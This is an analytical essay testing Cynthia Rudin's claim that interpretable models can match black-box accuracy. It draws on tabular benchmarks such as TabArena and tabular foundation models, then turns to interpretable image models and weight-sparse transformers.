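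Her complex models are deep neural networks, random forests and boosted decision trees. A random forest averages the answers of hundreds of decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. Boosting grows trees one after another, and each new tree corrects some of the remaining error. Nobody can follow hundreds of trees, so both count as black boxes. Her simple models are logistic regression and decision lists, which are short sequences of if-then rules. She expects the simple and complex models to reach similar accuracy only after preprocessing, in which the analyst cleans the data and builds useful columns from it. She also concedes that some high-stakes decisions may need a black box, although she had not found such a case in her work on medicine, criminal justice, power grids and credit.

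Rudin blames the belief in a trade-off partly on how researchers publish. Reviewers often reject papers that report small differences between methods, so authors have a reason to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals and to leave out datasets on which it shows no improvement. She also criticizes a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that shows models becoming less accurate as they become easier to explain. The chart has no units on its axes and plots no data.

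### Repairing the data

Rudin argues that interpretability can even raise accuracy, because people who understand a model can find mistakes in its data. Her example is her team's work on manhole fires and explosions in New York. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team improved performance much more by interpreting the models, correcting the data and starting again. In the process, they found that some of their assumptions about how the data were generated were false. Their most accurate models were sparse, meaning that they used few inputs, which the team had developed over many such rounds.

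This is a good argument for using readable models during development, but it doesn't show that the final model has to be readable. Once the team has corrected the cable records, it can train a black box on them, which might then be slightly more accurate. Rudin would reply that the difference is too small to matter once the features are good, and the 1% figure supports her for this project. In practice, a team that plans to deploy a black box also has less reason to build a readable model first, so it may never find the mistakes.

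### Recidivism and credit

COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. It uses more than 130 items of information. Rudin compares it with three rules that a program called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. She reports that the rules and COMPAS are equally accurate and have similar rates of each kind of error.

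CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimizes

$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, a rule stays in the list only if it reduces the training error by at least one percentage point. The program proves that no other list built from the same conditions does better, and it took less than a minute on the Florida data.

The comparison is weaker evidence about machine learning than it looks, because COMPAS is not a machine-learning model. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that COMPAS was no more accurate than the three rules, despite being secret and using 130 items of information, but it doesn't show how the rules would compare with a well-trained network. Rudin cites two other studies, one of which she co-wrote, in which interpretable and standard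 machine-learning methods predicted many kinds of reoffending about equally well. This is to be expected when outcomes are as noisy as future arrests.

Data-entry mistakes can also make a long questionnaire less accurate in use. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. Most mistakes probably change the score very little, but Rudin reports that some have determined whether a defendant got bail.

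Rudin's credit example is a fairer comparison. In 2018 FICO, the company behind the most common US credit score, ran a competition in which entrants had to train a black box to predict loan default and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead and won the FICO Recognition Prize. She reports that interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on these data. The organizers hadn't expected such a model to be possible, so they are very unlikely to have chosen the data to favour it. However, this is a single dataset, and the account comes from one of the winners.

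### How to read a generalized additive model

The winning entry belonged to a family that does well in most of the studies below. A generalized additive model gives each column its own curve and adds up the readings:

$$\text{score}(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d).$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_d$ are the values in one row, $\beta_0$ is a constant baseline, and $f_j$ is the curve for column $j$. When the outcome is yes or no, the formula $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$ turns the score into a probability. Suppose a hospital's model for the risk of death has a baseline of −2, which corresponds to 12%. The age curve adds 1.0 for a patient of 80, and the blood pressure curve adds 0.5 for this patient's reading. The total score is −0.5, which corresponds to a risk of 38%. A doctor can look at all the curves in advance and see how the model will score any patient.

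Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. This is a serious limitation because risk often rises at both ends of a scale. Very low and very high blood pressure are both dangerous, for example, but a straight line can only go up or down.

The explainable boosting machine is a widely used version of the additive model. It builds each curve by boosting many tiny trees that each use only one column, which gives the curve a staircase shape. It cycles through the columns so that one column doesn't absorb another's effect. It can then add a limited number of pairwise terms, which people can read as coloured grids with one column on each axis. Written as code, the whole model is a set of lookup tables and some addition. Proving that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score is much easier for this model than for a large decision tree, because a computer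 only has to compare neighbouring steps on the income curve, plus the rows of any grid that involves income.

An additive model without pairwise terms cannot represent a machine that fails when exactly one of its two valves is open, because the curves for both valves are flat. Adding a pairwise term fixes this, but the model may still miss a pattern that depends on three columns at once.

People also use the curves to find the kind of mistake Rudin has in mind. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described an additive model of the risk of dying from pneumonia, in which having asthma lowered the predicted risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care had saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home patients who needed that care. With an additive model,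 a doctor can see the asthma term and remove it. The edited model might score slightly worse on the old records but would be much better to use, and benchmarks that measure accuracy on past records can't show the improvement.

### Tests by other researchers

Rudin's cases come from her own projects, so independent studies matter more. In 2019 Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues published a systematic review of 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning for clinical prediction. Most of them reported the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

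Christodoulou's team sorted 282 comparisons by their risk of bias. In the 145 with a low risk, they found no average difference, though the confidence interval allowed for a gap of about three points of AUC in either direction. In the 137 with a high risk, machine learning did better, by roughly the difference between an AUC of 0.75 and one of 0.81. This pattern fits Rudin's complaint about publishing. The typical study had only about 1,250 patients, which leaves a complex model little to learn from. The reviewers also counted single decision trees as machine learning, so they were not strictly comparing readable models with black boxes.

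Kruschel and colleagues used stronger readable models in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*. They compared seven kinds of generalized additive model with seven standard machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets and concluded that there was no strict trade-off. This means that a readable model can be among the best, but not that one always is.

The other half of the trade-off is the assumption that simple models are easier to understand. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Andrew Bell and colleagues tested this on two public policy problems, for example by asking people to anticipate a model's output. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and people understood black boxes about as well as the supposedly interpretable models. They suspected that more information about a model sometimes confused people. Restricting a model's form makes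 it possible to follow its computation, but doesn't guarantee that a busy official will do so.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, September 2026) does find a gap. Selbæk and Hammer trained a random forest, boosted trees, a neural network and a support vector machine (an older type of black box) on 13 real datasets, eight of which had yes-or-no outcomes. On those eight, the black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model with smooth curves and 0.883 for a linear model. Replacing straight lines with curves therefore closed half of the gap. Because 0.917 is an average over four kinds of black box, the best one for each dataset must have done at least as well, so the true gap is probably a little larger.

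Selbæk and Hammer attribute the rest of the gap to interactions, meaning effects that depend on several columns together. They focused mainly on methods that explain a black box afterwards, and their results there support Rudin. One popular method, SHAP, credits each input with a share of the prediction. Selbæk and Hammer turned these credits into curves, added them up, and used the total to predict outcomes. The AUC was 0.895, about the same as for the additive model they had fitted directly. If they are right about interactions, a bank that deploys a black box and explains it this way gets its extra accuracy from the part that the explanations leave out.

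The rebuilt predictor reproduced only about 80% of the variance in the black boxes' outputs, but its AUC on real outcomes was just two points lower than theirs. At least on data like these, a program can predict nearly as well as the model it copies without matching that model's outputs closely.

### Comparing readable models with each other

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), the largest benchmark of interpretable models, includes no black-box models, so it cannot measure the accuracy gap between the two. It tests 16 methods on 216 real datasets, of which 137 are regression problems (predicting a number) and 79 are classification problems (predicting one of two categories). It excludes synthetic datasets, many of which come from exact physical formulas that some methods can rediscover.

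On regression, Billa and colleagues found a clear order, with explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression performing best. Characteristics of a dataset, such as how close to linear it was, helped to predict which method would win. Symbolic regression searches for a mathematical expression that fits the data. It is of particular interest to anyone who wants to deploy code, because its output is a formula that takes a line or two to program. On classification, they found no stable order, and none of the dataset characteristics they measured reliably indicated which method to choose.

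On regression problems, a study that tests only a linear model or a basic decision tree will overestimate the accuracy lost by requiring interpretability, because more accurate readable models exist. On classification problems, an analyst should try several readable methods, since nobody can tell in advance which one will suit the data.

Billa and colleagues also found that models that aim explicitly for sparsity take significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". One of these models takes longer because it searches for the best small decision tree instead of growing one greedily. The extra time is needed only in training, and a short list of rules takes very little compute to run afterwards. For most tables with a few thousand rows, the training time hardly matters, but it would matter to someone who retrains hundreds of models every night.

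### Tabular foundation models

Until recently, boosted trees were the most accurate black-box models for tables. In 2025 and 2026, tabular foundation models overtook them on the standard benchmarks. These are neural networks that learn from millions of tables and can then make predictions about a new one without further training. The user supplies some rows with known outcomes and some without, and the network predicts the missing outcomes in a single pass. The best-known series is TabPFN, from Prior Labs. Its first version handled 1,000 rows and 100 columns. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a model with 220 million weights that accepts a million rows.

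Most of the training tables are artificial. A program draws a random diagram of causes and effects, passes random numbers along its arrows to generate the columns, and picks one column as the outcome. The network has to predict hidden values in that column, and its weights are adjusted after each attempt. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a schedule of 550,000 training steps, each using 64 such tables. They also found that improving the tables without changing the network greatly improved results on regression problems. Progress has been fast, and there is no obvious reason to think it has stopped.

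Foundation models are a hard test of Rudin's claim because they are strong black boxes that didn't exist when she wrote, and because no one at Prior Labs or its rivals has to understand a new table, clean it or choose features for it.

### Elo ratings and errors on TabArena

The best place to run this test is TabArena, a public leaderboard that its maintainers keep up to date. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, after discarding duplicates, artificial data and tables that were really images. They included the explainable boosting machine, a readable model, from the start. Its developers helped choose the range of settings to search, so the leaderboard doesn't rely on a poorly tuned version of it.

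TabArena ranks methods by Elo rating. A rating gap of $\Delta$ points means that the higher-rated method should beat the lower-rated one on a share of datasets equal to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}.$$

Two methods with equal Elo ratings are each expected to win 50% of the time, and a method rated 400 points above another is expected to win $1/1.1$, or about 91%, of the time. Erickson and colleagues fixed the scale by giving a random forest with default settings a rating of 1,000. The method with the lower error on a dataset wins it, however small the difference. If one method had an AUC of 0.9001 on every dataset and another had 0.9000, the first would win every time and have an enormous Elo lead, although no user could notice the difference.

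TabArena has a separate measure of the size of the error, called improvability. It is the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the given method's error, averaged over all datasets, so lower is better. The error is one minus the AUC for yes-or-no outcomes and the typical distance between the predicted and actual values for numerical outcomes. Cheng and colleagues reproduce the full 99-entry leaderboard of October 2026. The table shows some of its rows, and the last column applies the Elo formula to each method's gap from the best explainable boosting machine.

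| Method | Elo | Improvability | Expected wins against the best explainable boosting machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% | 98% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 7.6% | 97% |
| RealMLP (neural network), tuned and ensembled | 1,476 | 15.1% | 78% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees), tuned and ensembled | 1,411 | 17.1% | 71% |
| **Explainable boosting machine, tuned and ensembled** | **1,254** | **20.6%** | – |
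| XGBoost (boosted trees), default settings | 1,209 | 20.8% | 44% |
| Random forest, tuned and ensembled | 1,173 | 22.7% | 39% |
| Linear model, tuned and ensembled | 988 | 33.8% | 18% |

"Tuned and ensembled" means that the maintainers tried about 200 settings and combined the best resulting models. The explainable boosting machine's row slightly overstates how well an easily readable model performs, because a blend of many additive models is harder to read than a single one. With default settings, the explainable boosting machine had a rating of 1,192 and an improvability of 22.2%.

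One can compare two methods by combining their improvabilities. If the best method's error is 20.6% below the explainable boosting machine's and 4.4% below Kumo-Tabular's, then Kumo-Tabular's error is about $0.794/0.956 = 0.83$ times the explainable boosting machine's, or 17% lower. This is approximate because both improvabilities are averages over datasets. By the same calculation, LightGBM's error is only about 4% lower than the explainable boosting machine's, and TabPFN-3.5's is about 14% lower.

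A 17% lower error raises an AUC of 0.900 to only 0.917, because the error falls from 0.100 to 0.083. Selbæk and Hammer reported these same two AUCs for their additive model and their black boxes. The match is a coincidence, since the benchmarks use different data, but it shows that "1.7 points of AUC" and "17% of the error" can describe the same gap. Selbæk and Hammer's ordinary black boxes had a much larger lead over their additive model than LightGBM has over the explainable boosting machine. A likely reason is that the explainable boosting machine can use pairwise terms and the smooth additive model could not.

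The leaderboard also shows that an Elo gap is a poor measure of the difference in error between two models. The foundation model Kumo-Tabular leads the explainable boosting machine by about 620 points on the 38 classification datasets and by about 1,250 on the 13 regression datasets. Yet the gap in error is almost the same, about 17% for classification and 16% for regression. The Elo gap is larger on regression because Kumo-Tabular wins more consistently there, by a similar margin nearly every time.

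### What is left of Rudin's claim

The claim holds up fairly well against the black boxes Rudin named. The explainable boosting machine beats tuned random forests more often than not. It loses to the best boosted trees on about seven datasets in ten, usually by a small margin, and the best conventional neural networks lead it by somewhat more. The simple models she gave as examples do worse. The linear model, which for yes-or-no outcomes is logistic regression, has an error about a quarter higher than LightGBM's. Rudin would object that nobody at TabArena spent weeks studying each dataset to build better columns for it. This is a fair objection, because the leaderboard tests every method on the data as they are and so cannot measure what people gain by correcting them. But her claim about logistic regression then depends on skilled human work that many organizations won't do.

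Readable models are no longer almost as accurate as black boxes when the black box is a foundation model. A 17% difference in error is big enough to matter to a large lender. The explainable boosting machine has not become worse since 2018, and the datasets are of the same kind, but black boxes now make less of the extra error that comes from learning from a limited sample. A network pretrained on millions of practice tables can avoid many mistakes that a network trained from scratch on 2,000 patients makes. In the formula for the measured gap, pretraining lowers $e_{\mathcal{H}}$ and leaves the accuracy cost $C(\mathcal{S})$ unchanged. Some earlier studies found "no difference" because their black boxes were weak and their tables were small.

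The same reasoning gives some hope for readable models, because part of the remaining gap may be their extra error, $e_{\mathcal{S}}$. To test this, one could have a foundation model label many more rows and then fit an additive model to those labels. A large improvement would suggest that the gap came from too little data, while little or no improvement would point to interactions that an additive model cannot express.

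The foundation models' lead also shrinks on harder data. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 142 datasets, includes tables in which the test cases come from a later period than the training cases, or from a different group, such as another hospital. Most real uses are like this. A bank, for example, trains on last year's applicants to make decisions about this year's. The results that Cheng and colleagues reproduce imply that TabPFN-3.5 beats the tuned LightGBM on about 79% of BeyondArena datasets, compared with 93% on TabArena. Prior Labs reports that conventional neural networks, when tuned and ensembled, still have the best results on the grouped, temporal and very large tables, but that its own model matches them once the very large tables are left out. The BeyondArena results don't include an explainable boosting machine, so they don't show how much of its deficit would disappear.

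An average over many datasets is also a poor guide to the particular decisions Rudin cares about. Parole and loan default are noisy, which shrinks the differences between models. Cheng and colleagues discard practice tables whose outcome is too hard to predict, and they warn that this may weaken their model on real data with a faint signal, which they say is common. A court or a lender should therefore compare a foundation model with an explainable boosting machine on its own records, which takes an analyst a day or two, instead of relying on Rudin's three cases or a leaderboard.

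## Images and other raw signals

Readable models do well on tables partly because each column already means something. By contrast, each number in a photograph gives only the brightness of red, green or blue at one point, and each number in a sound recording gives only the air pressure at one instant. In a talk against black boxes, Rudin lists pixels, words and "a bit of a sound wave" as inputs that nobody can interpret one at a time. A rule such as "if pixel 4,017 is dark, answer cat" stops working when the cat moves slightly to the left. The raw numbers have to be turned into meaningful features, such as an ear or a spoken vowel, before a readable rule can use them.

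Sometimes people build the features. Rudin's talk also describes 2HELPS2B, a scorecard that predicts seizures in critically ill patients from an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. A machine-learning program chose the items and the points. Brief rhythmic discharges count for two points, and an earlier seizure and four other patterns in the trace count for one each. A total of three means a 50% risk. Rudin reports that the scorecard is as accurate as black boxes and that it cut monitoring time per patient by 63.6%. But someone has to recognize the discharges in the trace, so the scorecard works on a small table that specialists make from the signal.

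Neural networks can do this step for photographs. The convolutional network, long the usual type, slides small grids of weights over the image, and each grid responds to one local pattern. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and later layers combine these responses into features for textures, shapes and objects. Training determines what each feature responds to, and most have no name. The last layer only adds up weighted features to give each category a score. Engineers call all the layers before it the backbone.

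### Comparing parts with prototypes

Rudin admits that computer vision has no clear definition of interpretability, and that limiting a model to a few pixels makes no sense. Experts explain pictures to each other by pointing at a part and saying what it resembles, and she starts from that. In *This Looks Like That* (2018), Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues built a network called ProtoPNet on this idea and tested it on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.

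An ordinary convolutional network first turns the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each a list of 128 to 512 numbers describing one region of the image. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes per species, which are lists of the same length. For each prototype it finds the squared distance $d^2$ to every cell, converts this into a similarity score

$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant, and keeps the highest of the 49 scores. A squared distance of 0.02 gives a score of about 3.9, and one of 0.3 gives about 1.5. The last layer adds up the weighted scores for each species. During training, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest real image region from a photograph of the same species, so that people can look at it. For one red-bellied woodpecker, the network matched the head to a stored woodpecker head with a score of 6.5 and the wing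 to a stored wing with 4.4.

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNets on six backbones. The versions built on VGG-16 and VGG-19, two older networks, were 1.5 and 2.9 points more accurate than the original networks, and the other four were 0.3 to 3.5 points less accurate. The best ordinary network reached 82.3%, and the best single ProtoPNet 80.2%. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets gave 84.8%, about as good as strong single models of the time, but combining ordinary networks also improves accuracy. *What You See is (Usually) What You Get* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Prototypes raised balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the categories) from 70.1% to 72.4% on the weakest backbone and lowered it from 84.0% to 80.5% on the strongest. A developer who wants the most accurate model starts from the strongest backbone, so the losses matter more than the gains.

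*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of these models, gives the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the last layer is a simple weighted sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. These reasons apply only to what happens after the backbone. One of the six backbones, ResNet-152, has about 58 million weights below its last layer, which determine which image regions count as similar. A user can see that the network matched two bird heads, but not whether it matched them by colour, beak shape or a twig in the background.

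There is evidence that this similarity differs from what people would call similar. According to *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025), the original ProtoPNet often compares an image with prototypes that mostly show the same part of the object, so ten prototypes may give far fewer than ten distinct reasons. Small changes to an image can also activate different prototypes. Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) report in *ProtoQuant* that ProtoPNet's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2% on a benchmark of such changes. The accuracy of their own design fell only from 87.9% to 86.2%, so the instability is not inevitable.

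### Predicting named concepts first

In a concept bottleneck model, a network first predicts a list of concepts that people have named in advance, and a second, smaller model then computes the answer from those predictions alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) applied this design to knee x-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and to the CUB birds, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can correct that one value and the model will recompute the severity of the arthritis. In the paper's simulations, such corrections improved accuracy substantially.

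Developers can train the two stages separately, or jointly by minimizing

$$\text{error on the answer} + \lambda \times \text{error on the concepts}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is an ordinary network. On the x-rays, the jointly trained bottleneck was slightly better than the ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a four-level scale. Radiologists use those same ten findings to assign the grade, which makes this result less surprising. On the birds, the ordinary network misidentified the species 17.5% of the time, the joint bottleneck 19.9%, and the versions trained in stages about 24%.

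The bird comparison slightly favors the bottleneck, because the ordinary network never saw the labels for the 112 attributes. Koh and colleagues also trained a network that had to predict the attributes as a side task but could use any features to identify the species. It got 16.2% wrong. So when both networks had the same information, requiring the answer to pass through the concepts raised the error rate by 3.7 percentage points, or about a fifth.

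In the bird model, the readable part is a weighted sum of 112 concept scores, so a birdwatcher can check which attributes count towards which species. The x-ray model's second stage is a small neural network, which is harder to follow even with ten inputs. In both models, an ordinary neural network produces the concept scores, and nobody can follow how it computes the score for a concept such as "black wing".

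The labels may also make the concepts look better grounded in the photographs than they are. The attribute labels for individual photographs were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote and gave every bird of a species the same 112 labels. A network could then do well by recognizing the species and producing its list of attributes, although the design is supposed to make it identify the attributes first. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) reports that a bottleneck trained this way matched 94.6% of the species-level labels but only 81.1% of the labels for individual photographs. A bottleneck trained on the individual labels did no better, matching 80.0% of them. Much of the drop therefore probably comes from labels that are hard to predict, but a concept accuracy of 95% still doesn't show that the model detects the attribute in a given photograph.

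### Concept leakage

Concept scores can also carry information beyond what their names describe, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose a model must tell crows from ravens using only the concept "black wings". Both have black wings, so an accurate yes-or-no answer can't separate them. But if the network scores crows at 0.9 and ravens at 0.7, the second stage can learn to call anything above 0.8 a crow. A user who reads the scores sees two birds with black wings and can't tell how the model distinguished them.

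*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) measured this leakage on artificial data with three concepts. A model given the true concepts predicted the answer with 74.5% accuracy. A network then learned to predict the concepts with 87.0% accuracy, and a second model trained on its scores predicted the answer with 95.9% accuracy. The scores must have contained information beyond the concepts, because imperfect predictions of the concepts could not otherwise be more informative than the concepts themselves. An unrestricted network reached 99.3%, so leakage closed most of the accuracy gap that the bottleneck should have created.

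The concept network in this experiment was trained without the answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes this commonly recommended approach, training on concepts first and the answer second, as a way to mitigate leakage, because the concept network gets no reward for helping with the answer. It may reduce leakage, but it clearly doesn't prevent it. The concept scores still vary with details of the input, and the second stage will use whatever part of that variation helps predict the answer.

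Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes most of the room for hidden information. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) tested this on the bird photographs. The accuracy of the plain bottleneck fell substantially, while that of the hybrid models, which also have a route around the concepts, hardly changed. Such routes are a popular way to recover accuracy, but *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) objects that they undermine the purpose of the design, since part of the answer no longer depends on the concepts. It instead proposes training the second stage to imitate a black box, using only named concepts as inputs. This is a better idea, though imitation can't add information that the concepts lack, so any large improvement would raise the question of leakage again.

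Because of leakage, the accuracy of a bottleneck with unrounded scores is an upper limit on what its named concepts achieve. Higher accuracy may also come with worse explanations. In the 2025 study of part prototypes, concept bottlenecks attached to vision transformers, a newer type of image network, were more accurate than a competing design but failed to give trustworthy explanations.

### Readable weightings of the input

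Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, changed the units of the network instead of adding a readable layer at the end. An ordinary unit computes the weighted sum $w^{\top}x$ of its inputs $x$. A B-cos unit first scales the weights $w$ to length one, written $\hat{w}$, and then shrinks the sum when the inputs and weights point in different directions:

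$$\text{output} = \hat{w}^{\top}x \times |\cos(x,\hat{w})|^{B-1}.$$

If $B = 2$ and the input is (3, 4), which has length 5, a unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) gives 5, the highest possible output, because its weights point in the same direction as the input. A unit with weights (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 with the input, so it gives 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Training rewards high outputs for the right category, so it pulls the weights towards the patterns the network has to recognize.

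For any one image, the cosines are fixed numbers, so each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights. Multiplying the tables together gives a single weighting of the pixels, and the score for "dog" is exactly the weighted sum of the pixels. A B-cos weighting for "dog" looks like the dog when displayed as a picture. Ordinary networks allow much the same calculation, but their weightings usually look like noise. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the method to graph networks, attributes the difference to this alignment between weights and inputs.

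Böhle and colleagues tested the weightings on mosaics of nine photographs. They measured how much of the positive weight for one category's score fell on the photograph of that category, which would be 11% by chance. The share was 90% for their version of ResNet-50. It was about 27% when a popular method of explaining networks after training was applied to the ordinary ResNet-50.

The loss of accuracy varied widely on ImageNet, the standard test with a thousand categories:

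| Backbone | Ordinary version | B-cos version |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, short training | 76.1% | 75.9% |
| ResNet-152, long training | 82.3% | 80.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 84.1% | 79.7% |
| Vision transformer, smallest | 70.3% | 60.0% |
| Vision transformer, largest | 75.8% | 75.1% |

Böhle and colleagues note that other researchers had carefully tuned the training recipe for the ordinary ConvNeXt, and they expect similar tuning to improve their version. For the vision transformers, the loss in accuracy nearly vanished as the networks grew, which is encouraging because the strongest systems are large.

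A B-cos weighting exactly explains one answer, but each new image produces a new weighting, and computing it requires the whole opaque network. Rudin criticizes heat maps that mark the important pixels because the map for "Siberian husky" can look just like the map for "transverse flute". B-cos weightings do better because they can differ between categories, but they don't provide a rule for predicting what the model will do with the next photograph.

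### Trees that imitate a network

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, removed the backbone. They trained a network on the MNIST digits and then trained a decision tree to reproduce its answers. Each branching point has one weight for every pixel and sends the image left or right according to the weighted sum. During training the branching is probabilistic, so all the weights can be adjusted a little at a time, as in a network. In use, the tree gives the answer stored at the most probable leaf.

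On MNIST's 10,000 test images of digits, a decision tree with eight levels got 94.45% right when it learned only from the true labels, and 96.76% when it also learned from a neural network's predictions. The network itself got 99.21%, so even the better tree made about four times as many mistakes. The gap was wider on a set of capital letters that had already been converted into numerical attributes, where a tree trained the same way got 81.0% and a group of networks got 95.9%. The loss therefore doesn't come only from working with pixels.

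In principle, a person can follow the tree's whole computation. An image passes through eight decisions, and the weights of each can be displayed as a picture. For example, one decision near the bottom of a smaller tree separates 3 from 8 based on the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. The full tree fits in a few lines of code and a table of about 200,000 numbers.

Decision trees that read pixels directly work on MNIST because the digits all have about the same size and position, so a given pixel nearly always shows the same part of the digit. Ordinary photographs aren't aligned this way, and later designs kept the tree but stopped applying it to raw pixels. ProtoTree, described in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), replaces ProtoPNet's last layer with a decision tree on top of an ordinary convolutional network.

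### Can vision models be readable without loss?

Rudin's main claim is about tabular data, but she makes a weaker version of it for images. She writes that even where deep learning brings major performance gains, "some forms of interpretability" can be built directly into a model without losing accuracy. She cites ProtoPNet, and in her talk she adds concept whitening, which replaces one standard layer of a network with one that aligns the network's internal features with chosen concepts. She reports that this causes no loss of accuracy and takes only one extra pass through the training data. In early layers, though, the features capture only colour and texture, so a picture of an airplane in warm colours starts out close to the concept "bed".

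Results since then have been mixed. Janusz and colleagues found that three readable designs scored between 85.4% and 85.9% on the bird photographs, beating an ordinary ResNet-50 at 84.5%. But three earlier designs built on the stronger ConvNeXt-Tiny, which reaches 88.4%, lost between four and seven points. On photographs of dog breeds, two of these lost more than eleven points. ImageNet has been harder still. Janusz and colleagues list ten prototype designs and count only three as working at that scale: InfoDisent from 2024, EPIC from 2025 and their own ProtoQuant from 2026. They call ProtoQuant's ImageNet accuracy competitive, but only in comparison with other prototype networks. The B-cos ResNet-152, at 80.2%, is also far behind the best black boxes. Google's CoCa reached 91.0% in 2022, though it had also learned from billions of other images.

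The three prototype designs that work on ImageNet also all leave a trained black box unchanged. ProtoQuant takes the features of a frozen network, assigns each to the nearest entry in a fixed list of visual patterns (about ten per category), and adds up the patterns it finds. This points to the best objection to Rudin's claim. An ordinary image classifier already ends in a weighted sum, but nobody calls it interpretable, because the features in the sum mean nothing to people. Prototypes attach pictures to the features and concept bottlenecks attach names, but the backbone still turns pixels into features, which is the difficult part. A small loss of accuracy shows that the last step of vision can be simple, but it is no evidence that the earlier steps can be.

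Rudin has a fair reply, since she treats interpretability as a spectrum and wants to find mistakes in consequential decisions. She mentions a pneumonia-detection network that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on x-ray images. A doctor who saw the model match that corner of the image with a prototype would notice the problem without understanding any of the backbone's weights. For this purpose, a partly readable model can be good enough, and it may be worth losing two points of accuracy.

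A concept bottleneck isn't enough for a proposal to replace networks with verified code. A prover could easily show that the model never lowers the arthritis grade when its bone-spur score rises, because that concerns only the second stage. But a patient needs a guarantee that the score rises when the x-ray shows a bone spur. That depends on the backbone and on a definition of a bone spur in terms of pixels, which nobody has written. The same problem arises in proving that a robot that steers by camera detects obstacles.

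## Language models built to be understood

The readable image models still did most of their computation in an opaque backbone. Guide Labs, a start-up, has done much the same for language by adding one readable layer to an otherwise ordinary model. OpenAI has tried the harder task of training a language model simple enough for a person to trace from input to output. Its models need far more compute, but a person can follow much more of their internal computation.

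Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, which it updates layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons compute new values from the numbers at a single token. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better.

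### Removing most of the connections

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron depends slightly on thousands of others. Most neurons also respond to a mixture of unrelated things. A common explanation for this mixture is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) discouraged superposition by forcing most weights to be zero.

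Training starts with a dense network. After every step, their program keeps the largest weights in each table and sets the rest to zero, and it keeps fewer weights as the first half of the run proceeds. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is left, so in a table that connects 10,000 numbers to 10,000 others, each number has ten connections on average instead of 10,000. The models are small. Most have eight layers, learned only from Python code, and handle 256 tokens at a time.

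To find out whether people can read the result, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task they looked for the circuit, the smallest part of the network that can do the task alone. A second training procedure leaves the weights unchanged and learns which nodes (neurons and other individual values) to keep, by minimizing

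$$\text{error on the task} + \lambda \times \text{number of nodes kept}.$$

The method replaces every node outside the circuit with its average value over the training text. The target was a task loss of 0.15, equivalent to always giving the right answer a probability of 86%. At any target loss, circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with the same overall loss.

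### The circuit that closes a string

In Python, a string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The sparse model's circuit for matching the marks has 12 nodes and nine connections, and Gao and colleagues drew all of it in one diagram.

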